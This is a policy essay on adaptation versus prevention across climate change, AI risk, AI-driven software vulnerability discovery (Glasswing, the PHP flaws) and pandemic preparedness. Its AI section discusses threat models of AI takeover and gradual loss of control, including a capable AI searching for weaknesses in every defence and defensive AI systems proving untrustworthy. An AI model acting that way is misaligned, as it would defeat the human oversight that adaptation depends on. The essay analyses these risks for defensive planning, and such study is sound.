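In 2007 Pielke and three other researchers, Gwyn Prins, Steve Rayner and Daniel Sarewitz, argued in *Nature* that nobody could enforce the taboo any longer. One reason was that emission cuts would take decades to noticeably affect the climate, and past emissions had already made some warming unavoidable. Another was that people were becoming more vulnerable for reasons unrelated to greenhouse gases, such as building on coasts and settling where water was scarce. After Hurricane Katrina in 2005, they noted, people argued about whether global warming was to blame, although scientists had known for decades that such a disaster would eventually hit New Orleans. The people most at risk were also asking for help, and developing countries had called for more attention to adaptation in the Delhi Declaration of 2002.

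The point about timing would have been enough to end the taboo, and it was just as true ten years earlier. The point about vulnerability is correct but easy to overstate. Pielke had calculated that losses from tropical storms in 2050 would be 22 to 60 times more sensitive to changes in society than to changes in climate. Those losses are measured in money, so they rise as more people own more expensive houses. They are a poor guide to deaths, or to what happens after 2050 if emissions continue.

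Gore publicly changed his mind in September 2008, when he told *The Economist* that he used to think adaptation took effort away from prevention, but that poor countries were vulnerable and needed help. Nobody had yet published the experiments on moral hazard, so he was moved by concern for poor countries rather than new evidence about public opinion. The magazine wrote that environmentalists had long compared adaptation to putting out a fire on the *Titanic*, desirable but less important than changing course.

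In *Al Gore Comes Around on Adaptation*, Pielke (2008) welcomed Gore's change of mind but warned that adaptation would remain an afterthought as long as governments saw it as a cost of failing to cut emissions. He wanted it to be part of ordinary development, and predicted that tying its funding to climate policy would leave it a poorly funded niche. The prediction has held up well. It is less clear that his alternative would have done better, because general aid budgets have been shrinking too. Foreign aid fell by 9% worldwide in 2024, according to Carbon Brief, and UNEP expected cuts announced in 2025 to reduce it by another 9–17%.

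As the taboo weakened, Oreskes and colleagues disputed the claim that adaptation was easier and cheaper than cutting emissions. They agreed that the world needed both, but argued that nobody can estimate the cost of adapting without knowing what people will have to adapt to, and that climate models gave too little local detail for that. A typical global model divided the world into squares 100 to 500 kilometres across, while people who build reservoirs and choose crops work at the scale of a town or a farm. For summer rainfall in much of the American Midwest, some of the 21 models the IPCC used in 2007 projected an increase and others a decrease, so farmers there would have had to prepare for either.

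This is a good argument against Lomborg and Lawson, who compared two costs while knowing one of them only roughly. It is a much weaker argument for putting adaptation off, and Oreskes and colleagues don't use it as one. A heatwave warning system is useful whether or not rain increases, and so are better defences against the floods a city already has. The uncertainty also made mitigation more valuable, because cutting emissions reduces the whole range of changes people might face.

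### Money the taboo cost, and money that was never coming

In 2023 developed countries provided about $26 billion of public money for adaptation in developing countries, $2 billion less than the year before. UNEP estimated in 2025 that developing countries would need $310–365 billion a year by 2035. The lower figure comes from models, and the upper one from adding up the needs that 97 countries had set out in their own plans and extrapolating to all 155 developing countries. The two methods agree fairly well, even though governments that hope for money have a reason to overstate their needs.

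| International public finance for adaptation | $ billion a year |
|---|---|
| Provided in 2022 | 27.9 |
| Provided in 2023 | 25.9 |
| Provided in 2024 (2026 estimate) | 28.2–31.7 |
| Goal for 2025, agreed in Glasgow in 2021 | 40 |
| Projected for 2035 if countries triple it | 85–120 |
| **Estimated needs by 2035** | |
| UNEP's 2025 report | 310–365 |
| UNEP's 2026 report | about 305 |

UNEP counts the 2024 total as only $1 billion more than the year before, so it seems to have revised the 2023 figure upwards. The gap is huge on any of these estimates, but it compares today's funding with needs about a decade from now and leaves out spending by developing countries and private investors.

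Most of the gap in adaptation funding would probably have existed without the taboo. In the Paris Agreement, rich countries promised to aim for a balance between money for adaptation and money for mitigation, but adaptation got $26 billion, about a quarter of the total. If the taboo was the only reason it didn't get half, adaptation might have received another $26 billion without it. That would have closed only 8–9% of the gap, which UNEP put at $284–339 billion. Even that probably overstates the taboo's effect, since by 2023 Gore had supported adaptation for 15 years. Lenders also have their own reason to prefer mitigation, because a solar farm earns money to repay a loan and a sea wall usually doesn't.

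Adaptation probably lost more time than money to the taboo. According to Carbon Brief, no country published a national adaptation policy until 2002, ten years after the convention, and planning sped up noticeably only between 2011 and 2021. By August 2025, 172 countries had at least one plan, though 36 of them had let theirs expire or go out of date. Governments could have done much of this planning in the 1990s at little cost. Nobody has worked out how many lives or buildings that would have saved.

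The taboo on adaptation now has little effect on climate negotiations. At COP30, the UN climate conference in Belém, Brazil, in November 2025, the poorest countries asked rich ones to triple adaptation finance to $120 billion a year by 2030. The EU and several other developed countries opposed this. The final text called for efforts to triple it by 2035 and left the baseline year unclear, according to Carbon Brief's *COP30* (2025). Global Issues reports that even if countries meet this goal, the money will cover only 20–29% of estimated needs after inflation.

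A year later, at COP31 in Antalya, Turkey, governments could not even agree to put the tripling on the main agenda, according to Mutsila's *SA’s triple adaptation fails to make COP31 agenda* (2026). A later draft of the conference's overall agreement, the Antalya Pact, dropped the $120 billion figure, Eco-Business reported in *COP31 draft retains adaptation finance pledge*. The final draft acknowledged that warming would pass 1.5°C, according to Das's *COP31 ends with no major deal* (2026), but the pact collapsed on 22 November.

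Accounts differ on who was responsible for the collapse of the Antalya pact at COP31. Carbon Brief's *COP31* (2026) reports that the EU, Britain and several climate-vulnerable countries rejected the text, which had no clear references to curbing fossil fuels or increasing climate finance. Chatterjee and Kung (2026), in *'Antalya pact' at COP 31 collapses as EU brinkmanship derails decision*, blame the EU for insisting on a reference to moving away from fossil fuels. Their article, written for Third World Network, an advocacy group critical of rich countries, reports that many developing countries would have accepted the pact despite its weakness on adaptation money.

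Both accounts suggest that the pact failed mainly over mitigation. It contained no firm sum for adaptation, so its collapse probably cost vulnerable countries little money, and governments separately adopted limited decisions on national adaptation plans and the Adaptation Fund. Some of the countries most in need of protection helped reject the pact because it was too weak on fossil fuels. These countries have thought about adaptation more than anyone, so their position is some evidence that adaptation doesn't make people complacent about emissions, although they were also the least likely to become complacent.

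### Bill Gates and the opposite worry

Advocates can also overcorrect. In October 2025, shortly before COP30, Bill Gates published a memo, *Three Tough Truths About Climate*. He wrote that climate change was a serious problem but would not end civilisation, that temperature was not the best measure of progress, and that health and prosperity were the best defence against a warmer climate. He still wanted to cut emissions to zero through cheaper clean technology, but he urged governments to judge climate spending by how much it improved people's lives, especially in poor countries.

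Critics objected mostly to the choice the memo seemed to offer between fighting poverty and fighting warming. The economist Jeffrey Sachs saw no reason to pit the two against each other. The climate scientist Michael Oppenheimer expected opponents of climate policy to misuse Gates's words. President Trump promptly claimed that Gates had admitted to being wrong about climate change, which Gates called a misreading. This was what advocates had feared in 1992. It is less clear whether it did any harm, because Congress had cut back the Inflation Reduction Act three months before the memo appeared.

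Gates also told reporters that he would accept another 0.1°C of warming to get rid of malaria. The American official Indur Goklany had made a similar argument in 2004, which Pielke quotes with approval. Goklany cited projections that about 8.8 billion people would be at risk of malaria by the 2080s even without climate change, and that warming would add at most 323 million. Halting warming would therefore reduce the number at risk by no more than 3.5%. Halving malaria deaths would cost $1.25 billion a year or less, while stabilising carbon dioxide would cost about $280 billion a year. The British government's chief scientific adviser, David King, replied that there was no real choice between acting on climate change and acting on poverty and disease.

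Goklany's numbers support King, though Pielke thought King was avoiding the issue. Cutting emissions also reduces floods, droughts and heatwaves, so it is unfair to weigh the whole cost against the effect on malaria alone. The malaria programme would cost less than 0.5% as much as the emission cuts, so a government could fund both while taking hardly anything from mitigation. Giving up on mitigation wouldn't guarantee money for bed nets either. Rich countries have been cutting foreign aid while still falling far short on emissions, and a finance minister who saves money on either can spend it on something else.

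## Preventing dangerous AI and adapting to it

Like climate advocates, people who worry about AI can try to reduce the cause of the harm, by influencing which AI systems companies build and who can use them, or reduce the damage, by helping society withstand the systems that exist. *Societal Adaptation to Advanced AI* (Bernardi, Mukobi and colleagues, 2024) calls measures that shape AI systems or limit access to them "capability-modifying". It defines adaptation as reducing the expected harm from AI, given what AI can do and how widely those abilities have spread. Training a chatbot to refuse to help with a cyberattack is a capability-modifying measure, while giving a hospital backup power is adaptation, because it protects patients in a power cut whichever model the attackers used.

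### A phishing attack in five stages

Bernardi and colleagues divide the path from an AI system to a disaster into five stages and look for ways to intervene at each. In their main example, a criminal uses a general-purpose language model to write phishing messages that trick employees into giving the sender access to their company's files, and in the worst case the company makes weapons.

| Stage | What happens | What could interrupt it |
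|---|---|---|
| Development | A company builds a model that writes convincing messages | Training the model to refuse harmful requests |
| Diffusion | Criminals get access to it | Releasing it in stages and cutting off customers who misuse it |
| Use | A criminal writes to the weapons maker's staff | Making staff contact details harder to find, punishing offenders |
| Initial harm | An employee falls for a message and the criminal gets secret files | Staff training, warnings about suspicious messages, a second person's approval to open the files |
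| Impact | A foreign state buys the files and copies a weapon | Planting false documents among the real ones |

Measures at the development and diffusion stages modify AI capabilities. All other measures are forms of adaptation, which Bernardi and colleagues divide into avoidance (making harmful use harder), defence (stopping it from succeeding) and remedy (limiting the damage afterwards).

Adaptation can reduce harm even when nobody controls the model. A criminal who removes the safeguards or steals a copy still has to find the employees, fool one of them and pick out the genuine documents. If avoidance, defence and remedy each halved the expected harm, an eighth of it would remain. This assumes that the layers fail independently, which may be too optimistic, because a model good enough to fool trained staff may also be good at finding their addresses.

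### Why restrictions weaken

The main argument for adaptation, made by Bernardi and colleagues, is that restrictions become less effective over time as more developers reach a given level of ability. They cite an estimate that computing for GPT-3 cost at least $4.6 million in 2020. Two years later, the AI company Mosaic claimed to offer the same performance for a tenth of the cost. By 2024, 29 organisations had trained a total of 56 models with more computing power than GPT-3. If costs kept falling tenfold every two years, a model that took $100 million to train would cost $1 million four years later, and a regulator trying to contain it would have far more developers to supervise.

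Helen Toner, a policy researcher and former OpenAI board member, explained in *Nonproliferation is the wrong approach to AI misuse* (April 2025) that this doesn't apply to every restriction. She points out that the most advanced models keep getting more expensive to train, so a rule that covers only those models can keep applying to a handful of companies. But a rule meant to keep a fixed AI ability, such as helping a novice attack a power grid, away from terrorists has to cover more people every year. Toner compares this to a world in which a nuclear bomb needs less and less uranium, until inspectors have to watch anyone with a large plot of land because of the traces in the soil.

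Toner uses the term "adaptation buffer" for the time between when the first model gains a dangerous ability and when that ability becomes widely available. During this time, defenders know roughly what attackers will soon be able to do. They could help power companies improve their security, stockpile protective equipment or expand disease monitoring. Delaying wide release lengthens the buffer, and so does better forecasting, because it lets defenders start before anyone has built the model.

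Estimates of the buffer's length vary. Toner wrote that within only a couple of years, a high-end gaming chip can often do what once needed a world-class computing cluster. In *Do AI Risks Require Extraordinary Government Intervention* (Knight First Amendment Institute, May 2026), the computer scientists Sayash Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan estimated that publicly available models trail the best ones by a few months at most. Their estimate matters more for misuse, because an attacker needs only access to a model and doesn't have to run it on a laptop.

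The shorter the buffer, the stronger the case for starting early:

time unprotected = time needed to adapt − buffer − head start

Suppose a hospital group needs 24 months to replace its old computer systems. It can safely start when the first dangerous model appears if the buffer is 24 months. With a four-month buffer, it would have to start 20 months before the model existed or be exposed for 20 months. Starting early would mean acting on a forecast and accepting the risk of a false alarm, which is easier when the new systems would be worth having anyway.

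### Measures for people who disagree about the danger

Narayanan and Kapoor had already argued for adaptation in *AI as Normal Technology*, published by the Knight First Amendment Institute in 2025. They expect AI to spread gradually, as electricity and the internet did, and regard an AI takeover as speculative. They also expect experts to keep disagreeing about this, so they want governments to favour measures that would help regardless of who is right. They call this goal resilience, meaning a system's capacity to deal with harm.

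Narayanan and Kapoor sort resilience measures into four groups and describe three of them as "no regret" policies. These three groups include measures such as protecting the free press, building technical expertise in government, and setting up early warning systems. The fourth group includes releasing powerful models openly and making AI widely available for defence. Narayanan and Kapoor admit that the measures in this group could make a superintelligence harder to control, but they would still pursue them cautiously and change course if necessary. Changing course is hard after a model has been openly released, because nobody can recall the copies.

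"No regret" also overstates the case a little, since money for early warning systems has other uses. Narayanan and Kapoor reject numerical estimates of catastrophic AI risk because there are no similar past events to base them on. But a government with a limited budget must still decide whether to spend on hospitals or whistleblowers first, and it can't do that without some view of which harms are more likely. The argument is strongest for measures that are cheap or that protect people against many other dangers.

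### An AI that nobody controls

Adaptation requires that people are still in charge. Courts must be able to punish offenders, engineers to restore a power grid, and governments to rerun a corrupted election. People cannot adapt if an AI system has taken control of those institutions.

Societies also tend to adapt by trial and error. Bernardi and colleagues point to declines in smoking and pedestrian accidents in Britain, but action on smoking came decades after people widely understood the harm. An AI takeover might allow no second attempt. Unlike a flood, a very capable AI could look for weaknesses in every defence. Defenders may also rely on AI, and if those systems are untrustworthy too, the defences could fail just when people need them.

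People who fear takeover have a further reason to distrust adaptation. Bernardi and colleagues count it as an advantage that adaptation allows more open development of AI, but people who think the most capable systems may escape human control see this as a drawback. Toner accepts much of the objection. She says that the case for adaptation buffers does not cover takeover, and she is much less hopeful that adaptation would help there.

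Bernardi and colleagues apply their framework to a gradual loss of control, in which companies, governments and armies hand over more and more decisions because AI seems more efficient. They suggest that governments could limit automation in high-stakes roles, require human approval for some decisions, and remove harmful AI decision-makers from important positions. These measures are sensible, but they have to work while people still hold most of the power. They also suggest investing heavily in making AI systems act as people wish even where humans can't supervise them properly. This is ordinary alignment research, so adaptation here is almost the same as prevention.

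Narayanan and Kapoor reply that many defences against human attackers would also hold back a misaligned AI. An AI trying to take over would probably need access to computers, money and laboratories, and better security would make all of these harder to get. This is a good reason to expect some protection against an AI slightly more capable than its opponents, but a much weaker reason to expect protection against one that is far more capable.

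The value of adaptation therefore depends on which harms a person expects. Suppose adaptation could prevent 40% of the damage from misuse and disruption but none of the damage from takeover. Someone who thinks takeover accounts for a quarter of the expected damage would expect adaptation to prevent 30% of the total (0.4 × 0.75). Someone who puts takeover at three-quarters would expect it to prevent only 10%. With the numbers in the climate example, talking about adaptation would do more harm than good if it weakened prevention by more than about 43% in the first case, or about 11% in the second. This makes moral hazard a more serious worry for people who mainly fear takeover than it was for climate advocates, though the climate experiments can't show whether the effect exists for AI.

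### Has AI safety neglected adaptation?

Bernardi and colleagues wrote in 2024 that efforts to manage the risks of less advanced AI relied largely on adaptation, while efforts aimed at more advanced AI mostly focused on changing or restricting the systems. Narayanan and Kapoor similarly complained that safety research concentrated on harmful abilities and that researchers knew strikingly little about how attackers actually use AI.

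Both papers argue for more adaptation to AI, but neither counts the projects or money going to it. Bernardi and colleagues cite adaptation's share of climate finance but give no equivalent figure for AI. Even a careful count of AI safety grants would miss much of what would protect people from AI, because the money comes from other budgets. For example, a health ministry that buys protective equipment is also preparing for AI-assisted biological attacks, even if that isn't its purpose.

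Governments had done some of this work. Bernardi and colleagues report that two American research agencies, DARPA and ARPA-H, invested in protecting infrastructure because they expected AI to become good at finding software flaws. President Biden's now-defunct executive order on AI included rules for screening orders of synthetic DNA. But in May 2026, Kapoor and Narayanan found the American record on resilience underwhelming. Members of Congress had so far only sent a letter asking the government to coordinate better on cyber risks.

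Kapoor and Narayanan blame the difficulty of resilience work more than hostility to it. Resilience needs new laws, money and cooperation among many agencies, whereas a president acting alone can restrict a few AI companies. Restrictions also place the burden on the companies that create the risk, which many people find fair. Toner suggests another cause within AI safety. Some advocates talk about terrorists because it sounds more respectable, although they are at least as worried about AI takeover. Listeners then think these advocates want to lock up AI permanently to stop terrorists, and the two sides argue about that instead of how to use a short delay.

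The AI safety field has not been as hostile to adaptation as Al Gore was early on. Several of the researchers who called for more adaptation in 2024 worked at the Centre for the Governance of AI, a research organisation within the field. The evidence supports the milder criticism that adaptation had low priority. For misuse, this looks like a late error, at least by governments, because some officials had seen the danger coming by 2024 and many of the measures were useful anyway. For people who mainly expect a takeover, giving priority to the AI systems themselves was reasonable.

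### Thousands of flaws, few fixes

Software security became a practical test of the adaptation buffer in 2026. On 7 April, Anthropic started Project Glasswing, which gave selected companies and open-source projects access to its Mythos model to find flaws in important software before attackers had similar tools. Restricting access to Mythos was a diffusion measure meant to give defenders time.

There was reason to expect adaptation to work. Kapoor and Narayanan note that defenders have used automated tools to find software flaws at a superhuman scale for years, although attackers could download the same tools for free. They also admit that earlier transitions were rough, and that 15-year-olds brought down leading shopping sites and search engines.

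Finding flaws turned out to be the easy part. According to Anthropic's *An opt-in vulnerability-finding service for open-source software* (2026), language models went from finding under 20% of the flaws in one academic test at the start of 2025 to over 85% in 2026. Anthropic (2026) also publishes a running count of the flaws its models find in open-source software, which anyone can inspect and reuse:

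| Progress by 2 November 2026 | Flaws |
|---|---|
| Candidates found | 37,966 |
| Reviewed by outside security firms | 6,376 |
| Confirmed as real by those firms | 6,009 |
| Reported to the people who maintain the software | 5,087 |
| Patched | 629 |

The reported flaws are not simply a subset of the confirmed ones, because Anthropic sent 3,225 reports straight to maintainers without an outside check.

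The security company VulnCheck counted only 217 flaws marked as fixed in its critical review, *After 7-months, Glasswing Overwelms Maintainers with Underwhelming Findings* (2026). *Anthropic's Glasswing Finds Many Security Flaws Yet Delivers Few Fixes* (Poireault, 2026) reports that another 4,866 had been sent to maintainers and were still open. Anthropic's own count of fixed flaws is 629, and *Glasswing* (Cornelißen, 2026) explains most of the difference. VulnCheck used the status in Anthropic's public ledger, while Anthropic counted every reported flaw for which maintainers have released a fix, even if they never answered the report. Maintainers have therefore patched about one reported flaw in eight by Anthropic's count, or about one in 23 by VulnCheck's.

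VulnCheck, which sells data about software flaws, draws harsher conclusions in its review than its evidence supports. Nearly two-thirds of the ledger's entries had appeared since 8 September, so many maintainers had little time to respond. The ledger also leaves out flaws that partners such as Microsoft and Cisco find and fix in their own products. But the age of the reports doesn't fully explain the low number of fixes. Even if all 217 fixes were for the 2,736 flaws already listed in September, only 8% of those flaws would have been fixed by November.

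By Anthropic's higher count, maintainers have released about 90 patches a month since Glasswing began. At that rate, they would need about four years to deal with the remaining 4,458 reported flaws, even if Anthropic sent no more. Some of these reports are wrong or trivial, so the true backlog is smaller, but somebody has to read each one to find out. Daniel Stenberg, who maintains the data-transfer program curl, received 45 reports. Of the 34 published by early November, 19 described no security flaw and six described minor ones. By then, the curl project's maintainers had so many reports from all sources that they had stopped handling the less serious ones in private.

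The danger from the open flaws is harder to measure. VulnCheck found that attackers had used only two of 442 published flaws credited to Anthropic. This may mean that most of the flaws matter little, or that defenders were ahead of attackers. The count doesn't cover unpublished flaws. The number of duplicates in the ledger rose from two to about 1,670 in two months, which VulnCheck takes as a sign that other people are finding the same flaws. Some duplicates may reflect late bookkeeping, and the other finders may be defenders too. But if VulnCheck is right, the buffer is already shrinking.

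### The PHP emergency

On 21 October 2026 the PHP Foundation released emergency patches for two critical flaws in PHP, a programming language that runs about 70% of websites. The flaws were more than ten years old. *PHP had a rough week for security* (Whittaker, 2026) reports that researchers had found several bugs in 2024, but maintainers didn't fix them because nobody could exploit them. In 2026 another team, with help from AI, showed that attackers could. *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (Ferreira, 2026) reports that a small group of maintainers had known about the problem all along.

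The foundation had planned an orderly release, but leaks forced it to publish early, and some website owners shut their sites down as a precaution, according to TechTarget's *PHP2Shell disclosure unravels after leaks forced early patch drop* (2026). Arghire's *PHP2Shell Exploitation Started Days Before Patches* (2026) reported that attackers made their first attempts on 17 October, four days before the patches, and that many servers were running outdated versions of PHP.

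For several days little seemed to happen. The first confirmed break-ins were on decoy servers that researchers had set up to attract attackers. By then security specialists were facing criticism because the attacks they had warned about were slow to appear, according to *CISA, security researchers confirm successful exploitation of PHP flaws* (Jones, 2026). Then, on 30 October, attackers began breaking into unpatched network security devices made by Check Point. They used data-destroying software against Israeli organisations, and from 2 November they attacked organisations worldwide without using that software, according to *PHP2Shell flaw exploited in chained attacks targeting unpatched Check Point gateways* (Jones, 2026). In December, *PHP2Shell postmortem* (Irei, 2026) still asked whether the episode had been a real emergency or "mass hysteria".

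Real attacks followed, but they were much smaller than many people had feared. Patching probably helped, because the attackers in the Check Point campaign went after devices that owners had left unpatched. But many web servers were also running old versions of PHP, and Whittaker still judged that the world had largely avoided a wave of mass break-ins. The flaws may have been harder to exploit at scale than people had warned. The owners who closed their sites couldn't have known that. A short shutdown does much less harm than a destroyed server, so even a modest chance of a break-in justified the precaution.

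### What defenders needed time for

In May, Anthropic's *Glasswing initial update* said the bottleneck was the human capacity to check flaws, report them, and design and install patches. Five months later, Anthropic still had too few people to check flaws. By then it had also widened access to its restricted models through three tiers, according to Drew Todd in *Anthropic Widens Access to Bug-Hunting AI. Remediating Is Still the Hard Part*.

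The restriction gave defenders more time, and they used some of it well. But much of the remaining work takes longer than the few months they had. Governments and companies have to train and pay maintainers, replace equipment that nobody can update, and get small organisations to install patches. This work didn't require access to Mythos and could have started when DARPA began preparing for AI that finds software flaws. It would have reduced ordinary cybercrime even if Mythos had never existed.

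The backlog also qualifies Kapoor and Narayanan's optimism about defenders. A large technology company can search its own code and send customers a fix, but a school or hospital has to wait for somebody else's patch and then find someone to install it. Kapoor and Narayanan called Glasswing "important but insufficient" for this reason, and wanted more help for schools, hospitals and power grids. More reports alone won't provide that help, and in curl's case they took up the time of the people who write the fixes.

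The PHP bugs suggest a cheaper way to start early. Leaving them unfixed in 2024 was defensible, because maintainers don't have time to fix every bug and nobody had shown that these were dangerous. But that decision depended on how good attackers were at exploiting bugs, and by April 2026 Anthropic had publicly warned that AI was changing this. Maintainers of widely used software then had reason to recheck the bugs they had dismissed as harmless, provided somebody paid for their time.

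## Pandemic warnings before COVID-19

Governments had far longer to prepare for COVID-19 than software maintainers had to prepare for AI that finds software flaws. Specialists had been warning of a severe respiratory pandemic for at least 15 years, and by 2019 they could name the supplies and legal powers that would fall short. Governments acted on some of these warnings, then let much of what they had built decay. The alarms of 1976 and 2009, which ended in accusations of overreaction, explain this decay less well than many people think.

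### Warnings from 2005 to 2019

In November 2005, while a deadly bird flu was spreading in Asia, President George W. Bush announced a national strategy for pandemic influenza and asked Congress for $7.1 billion. Bush said that once a pandemic appeared, it would be too late to prepare. His deadline was the start of a pandemic rather than a particular year, so it could not pass uneventfully as the climate deadlines did. It also gave officials no reason to finish by any particular year. Congress provided about $6 billion, which paid for flu drugs, vaccine production and masks, among other things. In 2006 the White House published a plan with more than 300 tasks for federal agencies.

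The Ebola epidemic of 2014–2016 killed more than 11,000 people in West Africa and led to another round of inquiries. *From Panic and Neglect to Investing in Health Security*, by the International Working Group on Financing Preparedness, which the World Bank set up, described the cycle of panic and neglect. The group's chair, the former bank executive Peter Sands, wrote that governments grow complacent as an outbreak becomes a memory, that preparedness competes with more visible spending, and that "the mark of success is that nothing happens". According to the World Bank's *After Ebola and Zika, Most Countries Still Not Prepared for a Pandemic* (2017), the poorer countries that had worked out the cost of preparedness put it at only about $1 per person per year. But only 37 countries had completed a full assessment of their weaknesses, and only two or three of those had costed a plan to fix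 them.

Three more warnings came in the second half of 2019. In August the US Department of Health and Human Services (HHS) ran Crimson Contagion, a four-day exercise with 19 federal departments and agencies, 12 states and 87 hospitals. In the scenario, tourists carry a new flu virus out of China. The exercise starts 47 days after the first American case, with a forecast of 110 million illnesses and 586,000 deaths in the United States. HHS's *Crimson Contagion 2019 Functional Exercise After-Action Report* (2020) lists what went wrong. The department was supposed to lead the response but had no authority to assign tasks to other departments and no money to pay them. It would need more than $10 billion immediately for vaccines and supplies. The country could not make enough N95 masks, which filter out most airborne particles, and foreign factories could not fill the gap. States closed schools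 at different times, which caused confusion.

In September 2019, the Global Preparedness Monitoring Board, which the World Bank and the World Health Organization (WHO) had set up after Ebola, published its first annual report. *A World at Risk* warned of a fast-moving respiratory disease that could kill 50 to 80 million people and wipe out nearly 5% of the world economy. The board reviewed the recommendations that experts had made after the 2009 flu and Ebola, and found that governments had carried out many of them badly or not at all. It set targets for September 2020, but by the end of that month COVID-19 had killed a million people.

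The first Global Health Security Index followed in October. Researchers from the Nuclear Threat Initiative, Johns Hopkins University and the Economist Intelligence Unit scored 195 countries on their ability to prevent, detect and respond to outbreaks. The average score was about 40 out of 100, and the researchers concluded that no country was fully prepared. The United States came first with 83.5.

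These warnings were specific about what would go wrong, although most planners had influenza in mind and nobody gave a date. It would be unfair to blame officials for failing to act on Crimson Contagion in time, because the final report is dated January 2020 and nobody can build a mask industry in a few weeks. HuffPost, citing the *New York Times*, did report that the Trump administration did little about many of the exercise's lessons. But the failure to act began earlier. HHS had designed the exercise because of problems it had during the 2009 flu, Ebola and Zika, and the Senate Homeland Security and Governmental Affairs Committee (2022) found that experts had been pointing out the gaps in planning for decades.

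### The swine flu that did not spread

The American swine flu programme of 1976 was a well-documented public health false alarm. In February 1977, two months after the government suspended it, the new health secretary, Joseph Califano, asked the Harvard professors Neustadt and Fineberg to find out what had happened. Their account, *The Swine Flu Affair*, describes officials who had good reason to worry but then committed themselves to more than they needed to.

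The evidence was one dead soldier at Fort Dix, 13 confirmed cases, and blood tests suggesting that up to 500 recruits had caught the virus. By 10 March, when the government's vaccine advisers met, nobody had found it spreading among people anywhere else. Most of the advisers put the chance of a pandemic between 2% and 20%. They did not share these estimates at the meeting but told Neustadt and Fineberg about them afterwards.

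David Sencer, who ran the Center for Disease Control (CDC), then wrote a memo that reached President Ford. Sencer called a pandemic a "strong possibility", described the choice as "go or no go", and proposed vaccinating 213 million people in three months. The deadline for making the vaccine was real, because manufacturers had to buy eggs within weeks to grow it. Officials could have decided months later whether to inject it, but Sencer presented the two decisions as one.

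By July the virus had still not reappeared. Ford asked the assistant secretary for health, Theodore Cooper, whether anything had changed. Cooper replied that a pandemic was still possible and its probability unknown. Most specialists thought the odds were falling every week, but as Neustadt and Fineberg point out, an "unknown" probability can't fall. If Cooper had told Ford in March that the chance was 10%, he would have had to give a lower number in July, and Ford might have reconsidered. This is a good argument for publishing probabilities and revising them, as the *AI 2027* forecasters do.

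The programme nearly collapsed that summer anyway, because insurers refused to cover the vaccine makers. Congress was slow to help until an unknown lung disease killed people who had attended a veterans' convention in Pennsylvania. For four days, swine flu seemed a possible cause. The disease was Legionnaires', but by the time laboratories had ruled out flu, a bill to make the government liable was already well advanced, and Congress passed it within a week.

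Vaccination began on 1 October. Ten days later, three people over 70 with heart conditions died shortly after getting their shots in Pittsburgh, and nine states suspended vaccination. A CDC official explained that 10 to 12 of every 100,000 Americans in their early seventies died on any given day, so some were bound to die just after a flu shot. He was right, but the agency should have told people this before the programme started. The states soon resumed. Then doctors began to report Guillain-Barré syndrome, a form of paralysis, in vaccinated people, and the government stopped the programme on 16 December.

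About one vaccinated person in 105,000 developed the syndrome as a side effect, and about one in two million died. Vaccinating all 213 million Americans would therefore have killed roughly 100 people. The 1918 pandemic killed about 500,000 Americans. A pandemic a tenth as deadly would have killed 50,000, so even a 2% chance of one meant 1,000 expected deaths. Counting only deaths, vaccinating everyone could be justified on the odds in March if the vaccine prevented more than about one flu death in nine.

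But the government could also have made the vaccine and waited, as one adviser had proposed. Neustadt and Fineberg suggest that Sencer should have set a trigger in advance, such as a second outbreak of a given size, and started injections only if it occurred. Leading sceptics in the states said they could have planned and vaccinated within two months of such an outbreak. Sencer's staff had objected that a shot takes two weeks to work, by which time flu could have spread through a city. This objection was serious, because in a real pandemic more people would have died as a result of the delay. But it grew weaker with each month that passed without another outbreak, and by October the case for waiting was clearly stronger.

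The episode damaged careers and reputations. The *New York Times* ran an article headed "Swine Flu Fiasco", and Califano replaced Sencer. A television science reporter told Neustadt and Fineberg that the CDC had "lost its innocence", and the two expected people to accuse it of crying wolf the next time it proposed something new. They were much less sure about the wider public. They thought the overall effect on public attitudes was small, but admitted that nobody had good information. *Swine flu of 1976* (2009), an interview with Fineberg in a WHO journal, states that the credibility of public health suffered. This is an impression rather than a measurement, but it is probably true among the journalists, doctors and politicians who followed the story.

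### The swine flu that did

A different swine flu, H1N1, appeared in 2009, and WHO declared it a pandemic on 11 June. Laboratories confirmed about 18,500 deaths. Researchers later estimated that the true number was around 280,000, still far below what governments had feared. Politicians at the Council of Europe accused WHO of exaggerating the danger and suggested that drug companies had influenced it.

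The French government had ordered 94 million doses of vaccine, but fewer than six million people took it. Both houses of parliament held inquiries, one of which produced Milon (2010), *Rapport de la commission d'enquête sur le rôle des firmes pharmaceutiques*, on drug companies' role in the government's response. According to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *32 remèdes pour mieux faire*, Senator Marie-Christine Blandin said the country had watched distrust of a health measure being built.

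The 2009 warning was not a false alarm, since the pandemic happened. It was milder than expected, but governments had to order vaccine before they could know that. The size of the French order made sense when officials believed that each person would need two doses. One dose turned out to be enough, and the contracts gave the government little room to cut the order. The mistake was agreeing to those terms, not buying vaccine early. Harvey Fineberg, co-author of the 1976 study, chaired an independent review for WHO, which reported in 2011 that it had found no evidence of misconduct and that the world was badly prepared for a severe pandemic.

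### Did criticism empty the French mask stores?

France is the best-known example of a false alarm leading to neglect. Roselyne Bachelot, the health minister in 2009, told a parliamentary inquiry that she had left her successors 2.2 billion masks. By January 2020 there were about 100 million. The Assemblée nationale's transcript, *Audition de Mme Roselyne Bachelot* (2020), shows that members of the inquiry already suspected this connection. One recalled that police had questioned Bachelot's chief of staff after the national audit office raised concerns about the spending, and that nothing had come of it. Bachelot said the mockery and accusations had been so violent that she could understand why some of her successors were afraid, and that perhaps they had decided doing too much was riskier than doing too little.

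Bachelot had a stake in this explanation, and she declined to say whether budgets had played a part. *Santé publique : pour un nouveau départ* (Deroche, Jomier and Vermeillet, 2020), which draws on ministry records obtained using the Senate's powers, instead traces the loss to a series of decisions about two kinds of mask.

The first kind was the FFP2, the European equivalent of the N95. The state's stock fell from 700 million in 2011 to 700,000 in 2016. Officials justified this with a 2011 expert opinion, which advised that fewer health workers needed such masks, and a 2013 policy, which made employers responsible for protecting their own staff. Neither document called for the state to give up its stock, and the expert opinion explicitly recommended keeping one. The state also did not check whether hospitals and companies were buying masks themselves.

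The stock of surgical masks lasted longer, with 754 million left at the end of 2017. In 2018, tests showed that about 610 million did not meet a newer quality standard, and the head of the health directorate ordered only 50 million replacements, with another 50 million if the budget allowed. According to Le Quotidien du Médecin's *Covid-19 : les sénateurs blâment l'impréparation du gouvernement*, 60% of the remaining 99 million masks were due to expire by the end of 2019, so the first 50 million would not have replaced even those. The health minister was not told. Deroche and colleagues also found emails showing that the same official had asked for a change to an expert report. The report had apparently advised a "stock" of a billion masks, but the published version referred to a "need".

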